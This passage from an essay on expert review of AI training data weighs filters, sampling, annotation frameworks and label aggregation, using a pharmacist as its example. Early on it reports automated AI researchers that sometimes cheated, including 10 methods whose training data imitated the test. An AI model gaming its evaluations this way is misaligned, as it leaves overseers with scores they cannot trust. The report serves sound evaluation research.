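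If reviewers have a right to be answered, the company only has to write a reply to a false alarm, but if each reviewer has a veto, a false alarm could stop the project. Noise in reviewers' judgments is therefore a better argument against strong individual rights than against giving reviewers a formal role.

People are also slow and expensive, and software now does some research tasks very quickly. In the main part of their study, published in August 2026, Chen and colleagues built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8. Each read the literature, proposed a way to fix a fault in a small model, trained the model for about half an hour and had a separate program score it. Five worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. The ten faults included sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong), deception and giving in to jailbreaks.

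For comparison, the team asked 28 human researchers for ideas. All had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the faults. Each had up to eight hours to develop a proposal, and together they covered seven of the ten faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting from a human idea did not improve the automated researchers' results. The automated researchers cost about $4 an hour to run, while the team paid people $150 an hour.

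The researchers do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The automated figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck probably raised it somewhat. Even so, a company would struggle to justify a formal role for reviewers by arguing that they invent better training methods.

Reviewers have a different job, though. The 28 people proposed solutions to problems that somebody had already defined and measured, while the pharmacist would ask whether the company had defined the right problem. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, automated researchers search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. They acknowledge that the automated researchers have nothing to work towards when a fault has no test. Their check for side effects covered only mathematics, college-level knowledge and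 following instructions, so a method that made the health assistant less sycophantic but also made it stop asking about kidneys could have passed.

Automated systems do some of the checking too. A Claude model read the code for every method before training, and a later scan found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, including 10 cases of training data made to imitate a test. A pharmacist could not review that many methods. If the company developed its assistant this way, she would do better to review the tests and the limits on side effects once, before the search began, than to read 150 proposed methods.

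### Premise 4: judgment without standing gives way to cost

For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people who built AI systems for high-stakes uses in India, East and West Africa and the United States. Of these, 92 per cent had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with data caused harm at a later stage, often long afterwards. The researchers blamed working practices that undervalued data quality, and judged that many cascades were avoidable.

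The interviews predate ChatGPT, and leading developers now spend heavily on expert data work. The interviews also concern the neglect of data work, so they are only indirect evidence about reviewers. An engineer who gets credit for a better model has little reason to welcome someone who wants to relabel the data, but the interviews did not test whether a formal right to object would have helped.

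Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, reviewed ways in which developers of general-purpose models had sought outside views. In one, Anthropic invited about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a model, then used the widely supported ones in training. Many other projects did not specify how the developer should use the results. Suresh and colleagues conclude that the effect of people's input on the model is "neither guaranteed nor transparent". OpenAI's own testers also had no guarantee that their views would affect the outcome, and the company launched its GPT-4o update despite their doubts.

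Informal judgment does sometimes prevail. In the projects that Suksakul and colleagues studied, authority often shifted towards whoever had the relevant expertise, regardless of formal roles. The chatbot's engineers worked hard to use what the support staff knew. But the company wanted a chatbot that solved customers' problems, and the staff's knowledge served that goal. The pharmacist is in a harder position if her extra question about kidneys makes answers longer and users like them less.

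A formal procedure can turn into box-ticking. The post-training lead could answer each of the pharmacist's comments with a polite sentence, change nothing and still comply with the rule. Her involvement might even make things worse if colleagues assumed that a pharmacist had approved the instructions. No rule can make the lead take her seriously, but written replies would let others compare her warnings with what happened later, which might discourage careless replies.

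The other drawback is delay. A wait of ten working days is short compared with the weeks that pretraining takes, and the company can plan for it, but it is a long time if the assistant is already giving dangerous advice and the team has a correction ready. A sensible rule would let the company make urgent corrections first and have them reviewed afterwards, although a company in a hurry may classify too many corrections as urgent.

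### From the premises to the conclusion

Premises 1, 3 and 4 are empirical, so experiments and case records could show them wrong. Premise 2 is partly a claim about what measurement can do and partly normative, because calling something a value judgment implies that people may reasonably want different things from it. The conclusion says what developers *should* do, so the argument also needs another normative premise: that developers owe the people affected by their models a reasonable effort to find problems early, even at some expense. Supporters often leave this premise unstated. Without it, a company that cared only about next quarter's revenue could accept all four premises and still decline to hire the pharmacist.

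Premise 4 has the weakest support. The interviews and consultations show that developers neglect data work, but the effect of outside views remains uncertain. None of them compares similar projects with and without a formal role, so they can't show that the role would have changed the decision. Premise 3 has slightly better support, but its evidence justifies asking reviewers and answering them more than it justifies giving them a veto.

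The argument also applies unevenly across the stages of training. Suresh and colleagues describe a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how far affected communities can shape a model intended for almost any use. Nobody can list everyone such a model will affect, or tell them what it will do in their lives. Suresh and colleagues propose concentrating participation on particular fields, such as clinical care, and on particular applications within them.

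Knowledge left out of pretraining is the hardest to restore later, but reviewers know least about how the model will be used when the pretraining data is being chosen. The pharmacist can comment in detail on a rubric for medication questions, but about a filter for billions of web pages she might be able to say only that it should keep the dosing handbooks.

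## Choosing the training data

A pharmacist who wants the health assistant to learn from dosing handbooks needs to know which decisions could keep them out. There are at least seven candidates:

- sources: which websites, archives and collections to use
- exclusions: which kinds of text to leave out
- the quality definition: what counts as good text for the filter
- the threshold: how much of the ranked text to keep
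- the data mixture: how much of the training text comes from each source
- synthetic data: what prompts a developer gives to a model that writes training text
- removal requests: whose text to take out, and how thoroughly

### How the seven decisions work

Developers usually choose sources by approving a list of websites, archives and existing datasets, but sometimes they rely on other people's online habits instead. For GPT-2, an early language model, OpenAI used web pages that people had shared on Reddit. Piktus, Akiki and colleagues note in *The ROOTS Search Tool* (2023) that 67 per cent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 per cent were between 18 and 29.

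Exclusions often rely on blocklists, like the list of biology terms in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment. A blocklist flags words regardless of why somebody used them. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan et al., 2022) describes a blocklist against pornography that also suppressed LGBTQ+ text. A list meant to keep out drug dealing could also remove advice on what to do after an overdose.

Removing duplicates can also damage documents. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) used a program that deleted lines repeating word sequences it had already processed. When the program checked lines as short as five tokens, it could cut "1 stick of butter" out of a recipe. It could also have deleted "Take one tablet twice a day" from most of the leaflets that contain it. This setting improved the team's main average but lowered scores on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. After inspecting documents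 by hand, the team set the program to ignore lines shorter than 13 tokens.

The quality definition is harder to inspect, because developers usually express it through examples, as the Olmo team did. A program turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a simple classifier learns to tell a reference set of good text from a random sample of the crawl. If the classifier works perfectly, it gives each document a score between 0 and 1:

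score = *r* / (*r* + *c*),

where *r* is how common such documents are in the reference set and *c* is how common they are in the crawl. Suppose plain health advice makes up 20 per cent of a medical reference set and 10 per cent of the crawl, while journal abstracts make up 5 per cent and 0.1 per cent. Advice pages score 0.20/0.30, or 0.67, and abstracts score 0.050/0.051, or 0.98. The filter ranks the abstracts higher, although the reference set contains four times as many advice pages.

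Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of this ranking in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* by training 350-million-parameter models on web text filtered with different reference sets. Stricter filtering generally raised scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But with most reference sets, very strict filtering made the models worse at predicting the reference text itself, in two cases worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl. The filters helped by removing bad text rather than by finding text that resembled the reference set. A pharmacist who approves an excellent medical reference set therefore can't assume that the filter will keep similar text, and needs to see what it keeps and discards.

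The threshold is the share of the ranked crawl that the developer keeps. Li and colleagues compared thresholds by training otherwise identical models and testing them. Their main measure, CORE, averages 22 tests after rescaling each one:

rescaled score = (accuracy − accuracy from guessing) / (1 − accuracy from guessing)

Corrected for guessing, a model that gets 46 per cent right on a test with four options per question scores (0.46 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 28 on a scale of 100. Keeping the top 10 per cent of documents gave a CORE score of 41.0, against 39.8 for the top 15 per cent and 38.7 for the top 20 per cent. Averaged over all 53 tests, the top 15 per cent scored 21.5 and the top 10 per cent 21.4, a difference too small to mean anything. The choice of reference set mattered more than the percentage kept. At the 10 per cent threshold, a reference set of instructions with answers and popular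 Reddit explanations gave a score of 41.0, against 35.7 for Wikipedia.

The data mixture determines how often the model trains on each source. Suppose the company trains on 1,000 billion tokens, and its pharmacology collection contains 2 billion. A weight of 1 per cent requires 10 billion tokens from that collection, so the model trains on each document about five times. The Olmo team limited such repetition when it calculated its weights.

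People's intuitions about how to weight data sources can easily be wrong. Li and colleagues replaced a third of the web text in two datasets with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, computer code and Stack Exchange answers, which developers generally consider good sources. This raised the CORE score from 23.7 to 25.9 with C4, an older web collection, but lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9 with their own, better filtered text.

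Synthetic data begins with a prompt. The company might ask a model to rewrite a web page as a conversation between a patient and a pharmacist, run that prompt on a million pages, and filter the results. A reviewer can read the prompt in a minute, and its wording affects every conversation. For example, describing the pharmacist as "reassuring" in the prompt would probably make the pharmacist more reassuring throughout the dataset.

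To act on a removal request, a developer first has to find the text, and there may be many copies. Li and colleagues found that removing all near-duplicates from their finished training set would delete 85 per cent of the documents. Deleting a patient's post from one page could therefore leave copies on others. The developer also needs a record of where each document came from, and that record is often lost when sources are merged. Even a thorough deletion affects only models trained afterwards, because existing models have already learned from the text.

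### Too many documents to read

Reviewers can't do this work by reading the whole corpus. At one minute per document, a person who works 2,000 hours a year reads 120,000 documents a year. Li and colleagues' finished training set has about 3.2 billion documents. Reading three billion of them would take 25,000 reviewer-years, or 75,000 if three people read each document. The 9.7 billion pages that the Olmo team scored would take about 81,000 reviewer-years with one reader per page.

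Even with more reviewers, many faults would go unnoticed because they don't show up in individual documents. A reviewer who approves a good leaflet can't tell from reading it that the corpus contains 40,000 copies, or that a filter has removed the dosing handbooks.

Random samples are much more practical for finding out how common a fault is. If a share *p* of all documents has the fault, the chance that *n* random documents are all free of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault rate of 1 per cent and a sample of 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So if a reviewer finds no faults in 300 random documents, she can say with 95 per cent confidence that the fault rate is below about 1 per cent. This limit is approximately 3/*n* and hardly depends on the size of the corpus. Reading the 300 documents takes five hours.

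However, this result is easy to overrate, because one per cent of three billion documents is still 30 million. If the reviewer notices only 70 per cent of the faults in the documents she reads, the limit rises to about 1.4 per cent. To show that a fault affects fewer than one document in a million, she would have to spend 25 years reading about three million documents without finding it.

A random sample of pages is a poor way to check for missing text. If one page in 100,000 comes from a dosing handbook, 300 random pages will contain one only about 0.3 per cent of the time, so not finding one is very weak evidence that such pages are missing. The pharmacist should instead ask for 300 of the discarded documents that mention drug interactions. If 12 of them should have been kept, the same is probably true of between 2 and 7 per cent of all the discarded documents that mention drug interactions.

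*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes another way to choose which documents to read. The researchers compared each new filter's ranking with an existing filter's and examined the top 20 documents among those that had risen or fallen furthest. A reviewer can see from these documents what would change if she approved the new filter, but she can't tell from them how common a fault is.

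### Do people know good training text when they see it?

Li and colleagues tested this in Appendix N of their paper. They asked 16 volunteers, all graduate students or professors in AI, to mark documents as good or bad for training a language model. The 499 documents were chosen at random from those that had already passed basic rules. The instructions included examples, such as a noodle recipe marked good and a notice for a telephone prayer line marked bad. Three volunteers judged each document, and the majority decided. All three agreed on 281 documents, or 56 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent expected if each had tossed a coin.

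The team then used ROC-AUC to compare these labels with the scores that different quality filters gave the same documents. ROC-AUC is the chance that a filter scores a randomly chosen document that people called good higher than a randomly chosen one that they called bad. Suppose two good documents score 0.9 and 0.4, and two bad ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The good document scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so ROC-AUC is 75 per cent. Random scores would give about 50 per cent.

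The filter that matched people well, AskLLM, prompts a language model to judge whether a document is helpful for training. Its ROC-AUC was about 82 per cent, but the model trained on its selection scored only about 28.5 on CORE. Several simple classifiers matched people less well but produced models that scored above 31. The best and worst of these classifiers had almost the same ROC-AUC, about 73 per cent, so agreement with people did not distinguish between them either. Results on most individual tests were similar.

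For a developer who wants a higher CORE score, this is good evidence against choosing a filter by its agreement with people's ratings. Li and colleagues suspect that people would choose text with too little variety. They did not test this directly by training a model on documents that people had selected. In a separate comparison, using AskLLM also did slightly better than using no such filter (28.6 to 27.5).

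The experiment is much weaker evidence about human judgment in general. The volunteers had to predict which documents would improve a model's test results, and they had no obvious way to learn that skill. By contrast, a pharmacist who checks whether a page gives the wrong dose has been trained to do so. The instructions also told volunteers to look for harmful content, such as personal information. Developers get no credit on CORE for leaving such content out, so some of the disagreement may come from volunteers following those instructions.

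Li and colleagues chose the 22 tests in the CORE score because the tests gave stable results even with small models, and they name fairness, other languages and safety as areas where the benchmark needs to expand. AskLLM's low score therefore means that its selection was worse for the abilities the researchers had decided to measure. A test of whether models ask about kidney disease might or might not rank the filters differently.

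Later research by Nait Saada and colleagues helps explain the result. They got their best scores on ARC-Easy when they used ARC-Easy itself as the reference set. They conclude that a filter's quality score mostly captures similarity of style or subject. The most useful text for a test may therefore be text that resembles the test, even if a reader would not consider it especially good.

Developers still use human ratings to check filters. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes a team that built a collection of Arabic web text and asked annotators to label part of it. One of the team's three classifiers agreed well with the annotators, and another agreed poorly. Such a check can show that a classifier fails to recognise what the team means by good text. But given Appendix N, it would be unwise to assume that the classifier that agrees best with annotators will also produce the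 best model. The research on cross-lingual filters used both kinds of evidence. The researchers read the documents that moved furthest, and they also trained a billion-parameter model on each filter's selection and compared test results.

### How BigScience chose its text

BigScience was a research collaboration to build a language model. It began in 2021 with time on a French public supercomputer and support from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. More than 1,200 people registered, and the paper *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) traces direct contributions from 365 of them. The collaboration built ROOTS, a corpus of 1.6 terabytes in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, and used it to train BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters.

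*The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes the four working groups behind the data. Data Governance helped define the project's values and its approach to using and releasing data. Data Sourcing and Preparation oversaw the collecting and cleaning. Privacy dealt with personal information, and Legal Scholarship studied the laws of different countries. The project made decisions by consensus. Before going ahead, groups were supposed to address the concerns of anyone directly affected or with relevant expertise, which gave those people something like a right to co-decide.

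Participants had an even clearer right to choose languages. The organisers started with eight of the world's largest languages and added others on the advice of language communities. After that, any three participants fluent in a language could add it if they promised to select its sources and guide how the project processed them.

Volunteers then listed sources at events that BigScience ran with groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. Their catalogue had 252 entries, with at least 21 for each language category, and other participants proposed 456 websites. Sources that the community selected and documented supplied 62 per cent of the final text.

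The other 38 per cent came from OSCAR, a collection of web text based on Common Crawl. The organisers had misgivings about it, because people whose writing appears in a web crawl have not agreed to its use. They included it because without it they were about a third short of the text they needed to make good use of their computing time, and BLOOM would have been harder to compare with earlier models.

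The project defined good text as text "written by humans for humans" and left judgments about content to the people who chose the sources. Native speakers of 13 languages then set the filter thresholds, such as how much repetition to allow and how few common grammatical words marked a page as spam, using a tool that showed them the effect of each setting. They also wrote the lists of words that flagged pornographic spam, with instructions to avoid general terms about sexuality. The filters removed 5 per cent of the Basque documents, 17 per cent of the English ones and 49 per cent of the Bengali ones. The project did not use OSCAR text in languages for which no native speakers could provide settings.

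These percentages show that a single cutoff for all languages would have been a poor substitute, since the crawl evidently differed a great deal between languages. They don't show whether BLOOM became better at Basque or Bengali.

The team collected code from GitHub and meant to filter it by features such as file length, but a bug made the program also discard all code that was not under a GPL licence. This licence requires people who distribute modified versions to share their code on the same terms.

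A small sample could have exposed the bug if the reviewer knew what to expect. If even a tenth of the files should have had other licences, the chance of finding none of those files in a random sample of 50 from correctly filtered data would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. The working groups could have approved every written rule and still missed the bug, so reviewers need to see the filtered data as well as the rules.

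BigScience also planned a permanent body to govern the data. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) proposed an international Data Stewardship Organization. The people described in the data, the owners of the text, the institutions storing it and the developers using it would have made decisions jointly. Communities would have had meaningful control over whether public collections included their language data.

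The project never fully established this organisation because, according to Le Scao and colleagues, it had too little time before training began. Ideally the governance rules would have come before the search for sources, but the project had supercomputer time only for a fixed period, so the groups had to work in parallel. BigScience asked some providers, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, for permission, and kept the sources separate until late in the process so that it could trace them. It judged that it could distribute 223 of the 498 component datasets.

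The governance structure BigScience created lasted only as long as the project. Piktus and colleagues later built a search engine for the ROOTS corpus. Anyone can use it to look for their own name or writing and flag a passage, but they have no right to an answer. The researchers intended the flags mainly for research on data governance, and say that future projects using the same hosts and agreements could honour the removal requests.

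Reviewers can still use the search engine to find rare faults among the corpus's 598 million documents. Piktus and colleagues found at least five passages from OSCAR that wrongly claimed Barack Obama was born in Kenya. Random samples of 300 would almost never contain one. A search for "Two Muslims" returned many OSCAR passages about violence or terrorism, while the results from Wikipedia and the selected websites were more varied. This is only one search, but it fits the organisers' view that people should choose sources with care.

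Participants had less influence over quantities and deadlines. The 21 Niger-Congo languages in ROOTS, which include Swahili and Yoruba, together supplied about 0.4 gigabytes of the roughly 1,600-gigabyte corpus, while English supplied 30 per cent. Three speakers could get their language included, but its share depended largely on how much digital text existed. BigScience had no legal entity that could pay contributors, so most worked as volunteers. When consensus was slow and a deadline was close, Hugging Face often committed its own resources to solve the problem. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have achieved what it did without those resources.

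### What to review and what to measure

Measurement works best when a decision has many possible settings and people already agree on the test. A person can't tell from reading a page whether a corpus should keep 10 or 15 per cent of its documents, but a developer can train a small model on each version and compare the results. When Li and colleagues compared ten ways of selecting data, results from models with 1.4 billion parameters correlated very strongly (0.956) with results from models almost five times as large. Training each small model took about 240 hours on a single processor, which is little computing time by the standards of the field.

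Human review is better suited to decisions about whose text to use, what to keep out and what the tests should cover. Reviewers can also judge these decisions from short documents, such as a source list or a prompt. Most of the seven decisions need both methods:

| Decision | What people should judge | What measurement can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Whose text belongs in the corpus, and whether its owners agree | How much text each source adds |
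| Exclusions | What to keep out, and which losses are acceptable | How much text each rule removes |
| Quality definition | The reference set, and samples of what the filter keeps and discards | Which reference set gives the best test results |
| Threshold | The cutoff for languages or subjects without a good test | The cutoff everywhere else |
| Data mixture | The test tasks, and any minimum share for a source | The weights |
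| Synthetic data | The prompts and a sample of the output | Whether the output improves test results |
| Removal requests | Which requests to grant | Where the copies are |

Thresholds are the least clear-cut case. For English web text, developers have dozens of tests and can use the results to set thresholds. BigScience had good reason to ask native speakers about Bengali spam, and a company without a drug-interaction test has a similar reason to ask its pharmacist about discarded medical pages. If the company later builds a good test, it can use the results to set that threshold and ask the pharmacist to review the test.

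She could do all of this without reading the whole corpus. Reading two samples of 300 documents, one from the medical text the filter kept and one from the text it discarded, would take her about ten hours. She would need more time for the source list, the exclusions and the prompts.

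## Designing annotation: categories, instructions and disagreement

Once the company has chosen its text, it needs people to label some of it. Suppose it runs a patients' forum and wants the health assistant to recognise harmful posts there. It hires annotators to mark 20,000 posts as harmful or not, with three people labelling each post. All 60,000 answers will be given under an annotation framework short enough for the pharmacist to read in an afternoon.

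### From the question to the final label

*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) lists questions for developers to answer at each stage of annotation, from wording the task to maintaining the finished dataset. Its example is an invented project, much like the forum, in which a team wants 20,000 tweets rated for toxicity.

The team begins with the task, which is the question it asks annotators. In the invented project, annotators see each tweet alone and have to guess what the conversation was about. A reviewer who saw this plan could ask the team to show the surrounding messages, which would be an easy change before labelling starts.

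The categories are the answers annotators can choose from. If the forum's only categories are "harmful" and "not harmful", a post that insults people on antidepressants gets the same label as a polite one that tells somebody to double their dose of a blood thinner. The pharmacist would probably want separate categories for these posts, because the assistant should hide the first and correct the second.

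The instructions define the categories. Díaz and colleagues' imaginary team counts a comment as toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful or otherwise likely to make someone leave a discussion". A pharmacist could see from that one sentence that the polite advice about blood thinners would not count as toxic.

The examples in the instructions can steer people in ways the team does not intend. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 tests of language understanding for which crowdworkers had written the questions. On average, 73 per cent of the examples in the instructions followed one pattern, and so did about 61 per cent of the questions the workers wrote. For questions about how long events last, every example used the words "how long", and so did 88 per cent of the workers' questions. For two of the tests, the main pattern was much rarer in questions written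 without examples, which is good evidence that the examples caused it.

The pattern also affected scores. Small language models trained only on questions with the pattern scored 56 out of 100 on similar questions and 42 on the rest. When trained on both kinds, they scored 56 and 52. Larger models lost less, so the effect on today's models may be modest. The study is also most relevant to demonstrations, because the workers were writing questions rather than labelling. The pharmacist would still do well to check whether all the examples of harmful posts are insults.

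The team then chooses its annotators. In Díaz and colleagues' example, it looks for people who have experienced online harassment and rejects anyone who fails to mark certain tweets as toxic. Since the team picked those tweets, it ends up with people who share some of its views. Díaz and colleagues also cite research in which medical experts were more likely than other people to mark a text as stating a medical fact when it didn't, because they already knew the fact was true. The pharmacist may therefore be better at reviewing the instructions than at labelling the posts.

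In a pilot round, a few people try out the framework. Members of the imaginary team label 50 tweets each, run several small trials with different wordings, and keep the wording that annotators find least confusing. This is probably the best time for a reviewer to step in, because she can look at real labels and the framework is still easy to change. She should look especially for posts that everyone found easy to label but labelled wrongly.

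During the main round, the team checks quality, for example by discarding answers that came too fast or by comparing annotators with one another or with answers it already trusts. Comparison with trusted answers can't distinguish an annotator who thinks one of them is wrong from a careless annotator, so a reviewer should be able to see and change those answers. Finally, the team applies its aggregation rule to the three answers for each post.

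### Recording different views or enforcing one

How a team should treat disagreement depends on what it wants the labels for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches. Descriptive annotation records what each annotator believes, as a survey would. In prescriptive annotation, the team asks annotators to apply one belief written into its guidelines, even if they disagree with it.

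The researchers tried both on 200 Twitter posts, with 60 annotators randomly assigned to three groups of 20. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" A second group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the same question as the second group but had only a short definition.

Average agreement was 74 per cent among people giving their personal opinion, 94 per cent with detailed guidelines and 73 per cent with the short definition. Fleiss' kappa, the counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15 respectively. The short definition did not increase agreement, apparently because annotators fell back on their own opinions. A company that defines harm in one sentence is therefore unlikely to get consistent labels. The experiment shows that people could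 follow the detailed guidelines, but not whether those guidelines were good.

Prescriptive annotation suits a system that has to follow a policy, such as a model that enforces a social media company's content rules. Disagreement then needs fixing, because it means that annotators have misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear. Röttger and colleagues add that this approach states the chosen belief in writing, so people can challenge it.

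Descriptive annotation is right when a developer wants to know how views differ, for example whether patients of different ages would accept the same reply. Disagreement is then part of the result, although the developer can't easily tell a real difference of opinion from a mistake. Representing a population also takes many annotators. One study that Röttger and colleagues mention used 641 annotators for only 15 examples.

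In their view, the labels in most datasets neither recorded a range of beliefs nor applied one consistently. The company could avoid this by using the two approaches in turn. It could ask a broad group of patients which posts they find harmful, use their answers to write a rule, and then have annotators apply it. A reviewer would check who took part in the survey, and later whether the rule made sense.

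### Ten annotators and one post

Suppose ten annotators read the post "Anyone still on antidepressants after a year just isn't trying". Seven of them have never taken antidepressants, and one of the seven calls the post harmful. The other three have taken them, and all three call it harmful. By majority vote the post is not harmful, since only 4 of the 10 object to it. If the two groups count equally, the score is the average of their shares:

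(1/7 + 3/3) / 2 = (0.14 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.57

This is over half, so the post is harmful. Other rules are possible too:

| Aggregation rule | Result for this post | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all annotators | 4/10 = 0.40 | Not harmful |
| Equal weight for each group | 0.57 | Harmful |
| Harmful if at least 30 per cent say so | 0.40 | Harmful |
| Harmful if most of either group say so | 3/3 in one group | Harmful |
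| Keep the groups' answers separate | 14 per cent and 100 per cent | No single label |

More generally, if people who have taken antidepressants have a weight of *w*, the score is *w* + (1 − *w*)/7, which exceeds one half when *w* is above 5/12, or about 42 per cent. Majority vote gives them a weight of 30 per cent, their share of the annotators the company happened to hire.

However, equal weighting makes a mistake by someone in the smaller group matter more. Each of the three now supplies a sixth of the result, while each of the seven supplies a fourteenth. If one of the three had clicked the wrong button, the score would be 0.40 and the label would change. A company that wants to give a small group a large say should recruit more people from it.

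*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes the weight given to each group of annotators an explicit choice. Its model learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new post. Whoever runs the system allocates the seats on a jury to groups of annotators. The program then repeatedly fills the seats with annotators from those groups, predicts their answers and reports a typical result. On a jury of 12 with six people who had taken antidepressants, an average of about 6.9 members would call the post harmful. With four such people, the average would be about 5.1.

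In one study, 18 moderators of online communities composed juries for judging toxic comments. The share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original dataset. The share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as large, which is possible only because the dataset had very few. The juries changed 14 per cent of the classifications.

So the choice of annotators can matter a great deal, but judging whether the new classifications were better requires first deciding whose view should count. The jurors are also only predictions of annotators' judgments. The annotators do not discuss the post, and the moderators decide how many seats each group gets. A formal role in such a system would therefore need to include a say in that decision.

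In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) argue that majority voting routinely silences minorities. They started with about 31,000 papers published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025, and analysed 346 about how researchers select annotators and combine their labels. They conclude that developers too often treat disagreement as noise. They think measures of agreement make this worse, because a team can raise its score by removing divergent annotators or labels.

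That is a real danger, but the review groups papers by theme and does not pool their results, so it doesn't show how often majority voting gives a misleading label. Its figure for the effect of changing a jury is the same 14 per cent from Gordon and colleagues, so it adds no independent support. Some disagreement is also noise, and majority voting is a good remedy when, for example, one of three annotators misses the word "not" in a post.

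### Whom annotators ask

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) examines who decides what a label means. The researchers spent several weeks at two companies that label images for clients. One, in Buenos Aires, employed about 200 data workers, many from very poor neighbourhoods. The other, in Sofia, used about 60 freelancers, nearly all refugees from the Middle East. The researchers carried out 24 interviews there and elsewhere, with annotators, managers and engineers who use such labels.

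In Buenos Aires, annotators took their questions to a reviewer, who could pass them to a team leader, then to the quality department and finally to the client. Annotators rarely settled a question among themselves. One reviewer was certain of her interpretation until a client corrected it, and she then decided that she had "been wrong all along". Nobody recorded who had made each decision or why. People at both companies defined quality in much the same way, as doing what the client expects.

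When one prospective customer let the Buenos Aires team invent its own categories for vehicles at a petrol station, the team found this freedom uncomfortable and tried to guess which categories the customer would value.

In Sofia, a client wanted annotators to sort faces by sex, age and ethnicity. Its seven ethnic labels included Chinese, Japanese and Korean, but nothing specific to the Middle East, where most of the annotators came from. The age bands overlapped, so a 16-year-old could be labelled either a girl or a woman. Yet the annotators found the labels obvious, and the project manager said nobody had asked him about it.

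This is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on annotators' questions, because a log of them would have been empty. The fieldwork is small, dates from 2019 and concerns images, and the researchers picked companies with clear hierarchies, where they expected to see power exercised. But it does show that a duty to reply would have to bind the client too. If only the annotation company had that duty, it would just pass on whatever the client decided.

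### When annotators help to write the categories

Annotators were much more forthcoming in a project that Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reimagining Data Work*. In the project, 79 people from 35 countries, with experience in journalism or gender issues, were brought together to label news reports about violence against women. The organisers drafted a list of good and bad reporting practices and invited participants to change it. They held a workshop in three languages for 50 people in December 2024, then one in Spanish and one in English in 2025. Afterwards, 28 people continued labelling on their own, averaging 15.5 articles each.

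Participants added categories that the organisers had missed, such as using the passive voice to excuse a killer, which is common in Spanish-language news. After discussions about photographs, the organisers extended the task to cover images. The workshops also exposed a translation problem. The draft gave "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language, but in Spanish this became "crimen pasional", a phrase that people have historically used to excuse murder.

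Participants still disagreed on some points, such as whether reports should give the exact location of a crime. The organisers gave up on a single list for everyone and looked for what they call "tactical consensus", a negotiated agreement that is good enough for a particular setting. The Spanish speakers, most of them from Latin America, reached one. The English-language group, whose members lived as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, found this harder.

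People who continued labelling had a group chat, a weekly meeting and a shared board where they could propose changes. That is close to a question log, but the organisers revised the list themselves, and Gao and colleagues describe no duty to answer each proposal. Participation also took effort, and more than a third of the about 45 people who attended the second round of workshops did not go on to label articles.

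The account comes from the organisers, who drew on recordings, boards and surveys and had no comparison group. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the participants' shared feminist commitments made agreement easier. Even so, the account is fairly convincing evidence that people who know a subject will find gaps in the categories if somebody invites them to look. Nobody invited the annotators in Sofia to do so, and perhaps they had no reason to think the client would welcome their questions.

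### A formal role in annotation

Suppose an annotator on the forum project reads a reply that gives the correct maximum dose of paracetamol to someone who sounds desperate. The reply could help that person take an overdose, but neither "insult" nor "dangerous advice" fits it.

With a formal role, she can answer "none of these" and give a one-line reason. Her question goes into a log that the other annotators, the pharmacist and the post-training lead can read. She or anyone else on the project can propose a new category, perhaps "accurate but risky". The lead must accept or reject it within, say, five working days, and the log records the decision, who made it and why. If he accepts it, the company relabels the affected posts.

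The annotator can set the agenda and is entitled to an answer, but the company still decides. The "none of these" option also helps when people are reluctant to ask questions. If annotators choose it for 600 of the 20,000 posts, the company knows that something is wrong with the categories even if the log is empty. The option would not have helped much in Sofia, where the annotators thought the labels were obvious, so the pharmacist should also read a sample of ordinary answers.

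Re-labelling is easier if the company knows which rule each annotator used. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording the rule with each label, since most annotation methods lose the connection between them. Suppose annotators cited rule 4 for 1,200 posts. If the company then narrows the rule, it needs to recheck only those posts. If it widens the rule, it has to search the other 18,800 posts for any that now fall under it.

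Díaz and colleagues warn that labels may go out of date when legal definitions or medical standards change, and ask developers whether they plan to update their data. Munir and colleagues want annotators to help write the guidelines and to record their own discretionary decisions in update logs. Both proposals would give reviewers useful records, but they would be stronger if they included a duty to reply.

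### Cost, consistency and the need for a single rule

The log itself adds little work. At 30 seconds per answer, the 60,000 answers take 500 hours. If the annotators raise 40 different questions and each takes 15 minutes to settle, that adds 10 hours, or 2 per cent. Having three people re-label 1,200 posts takes another 30 hours, but re-labelling all 20,000 would take 500 hours.

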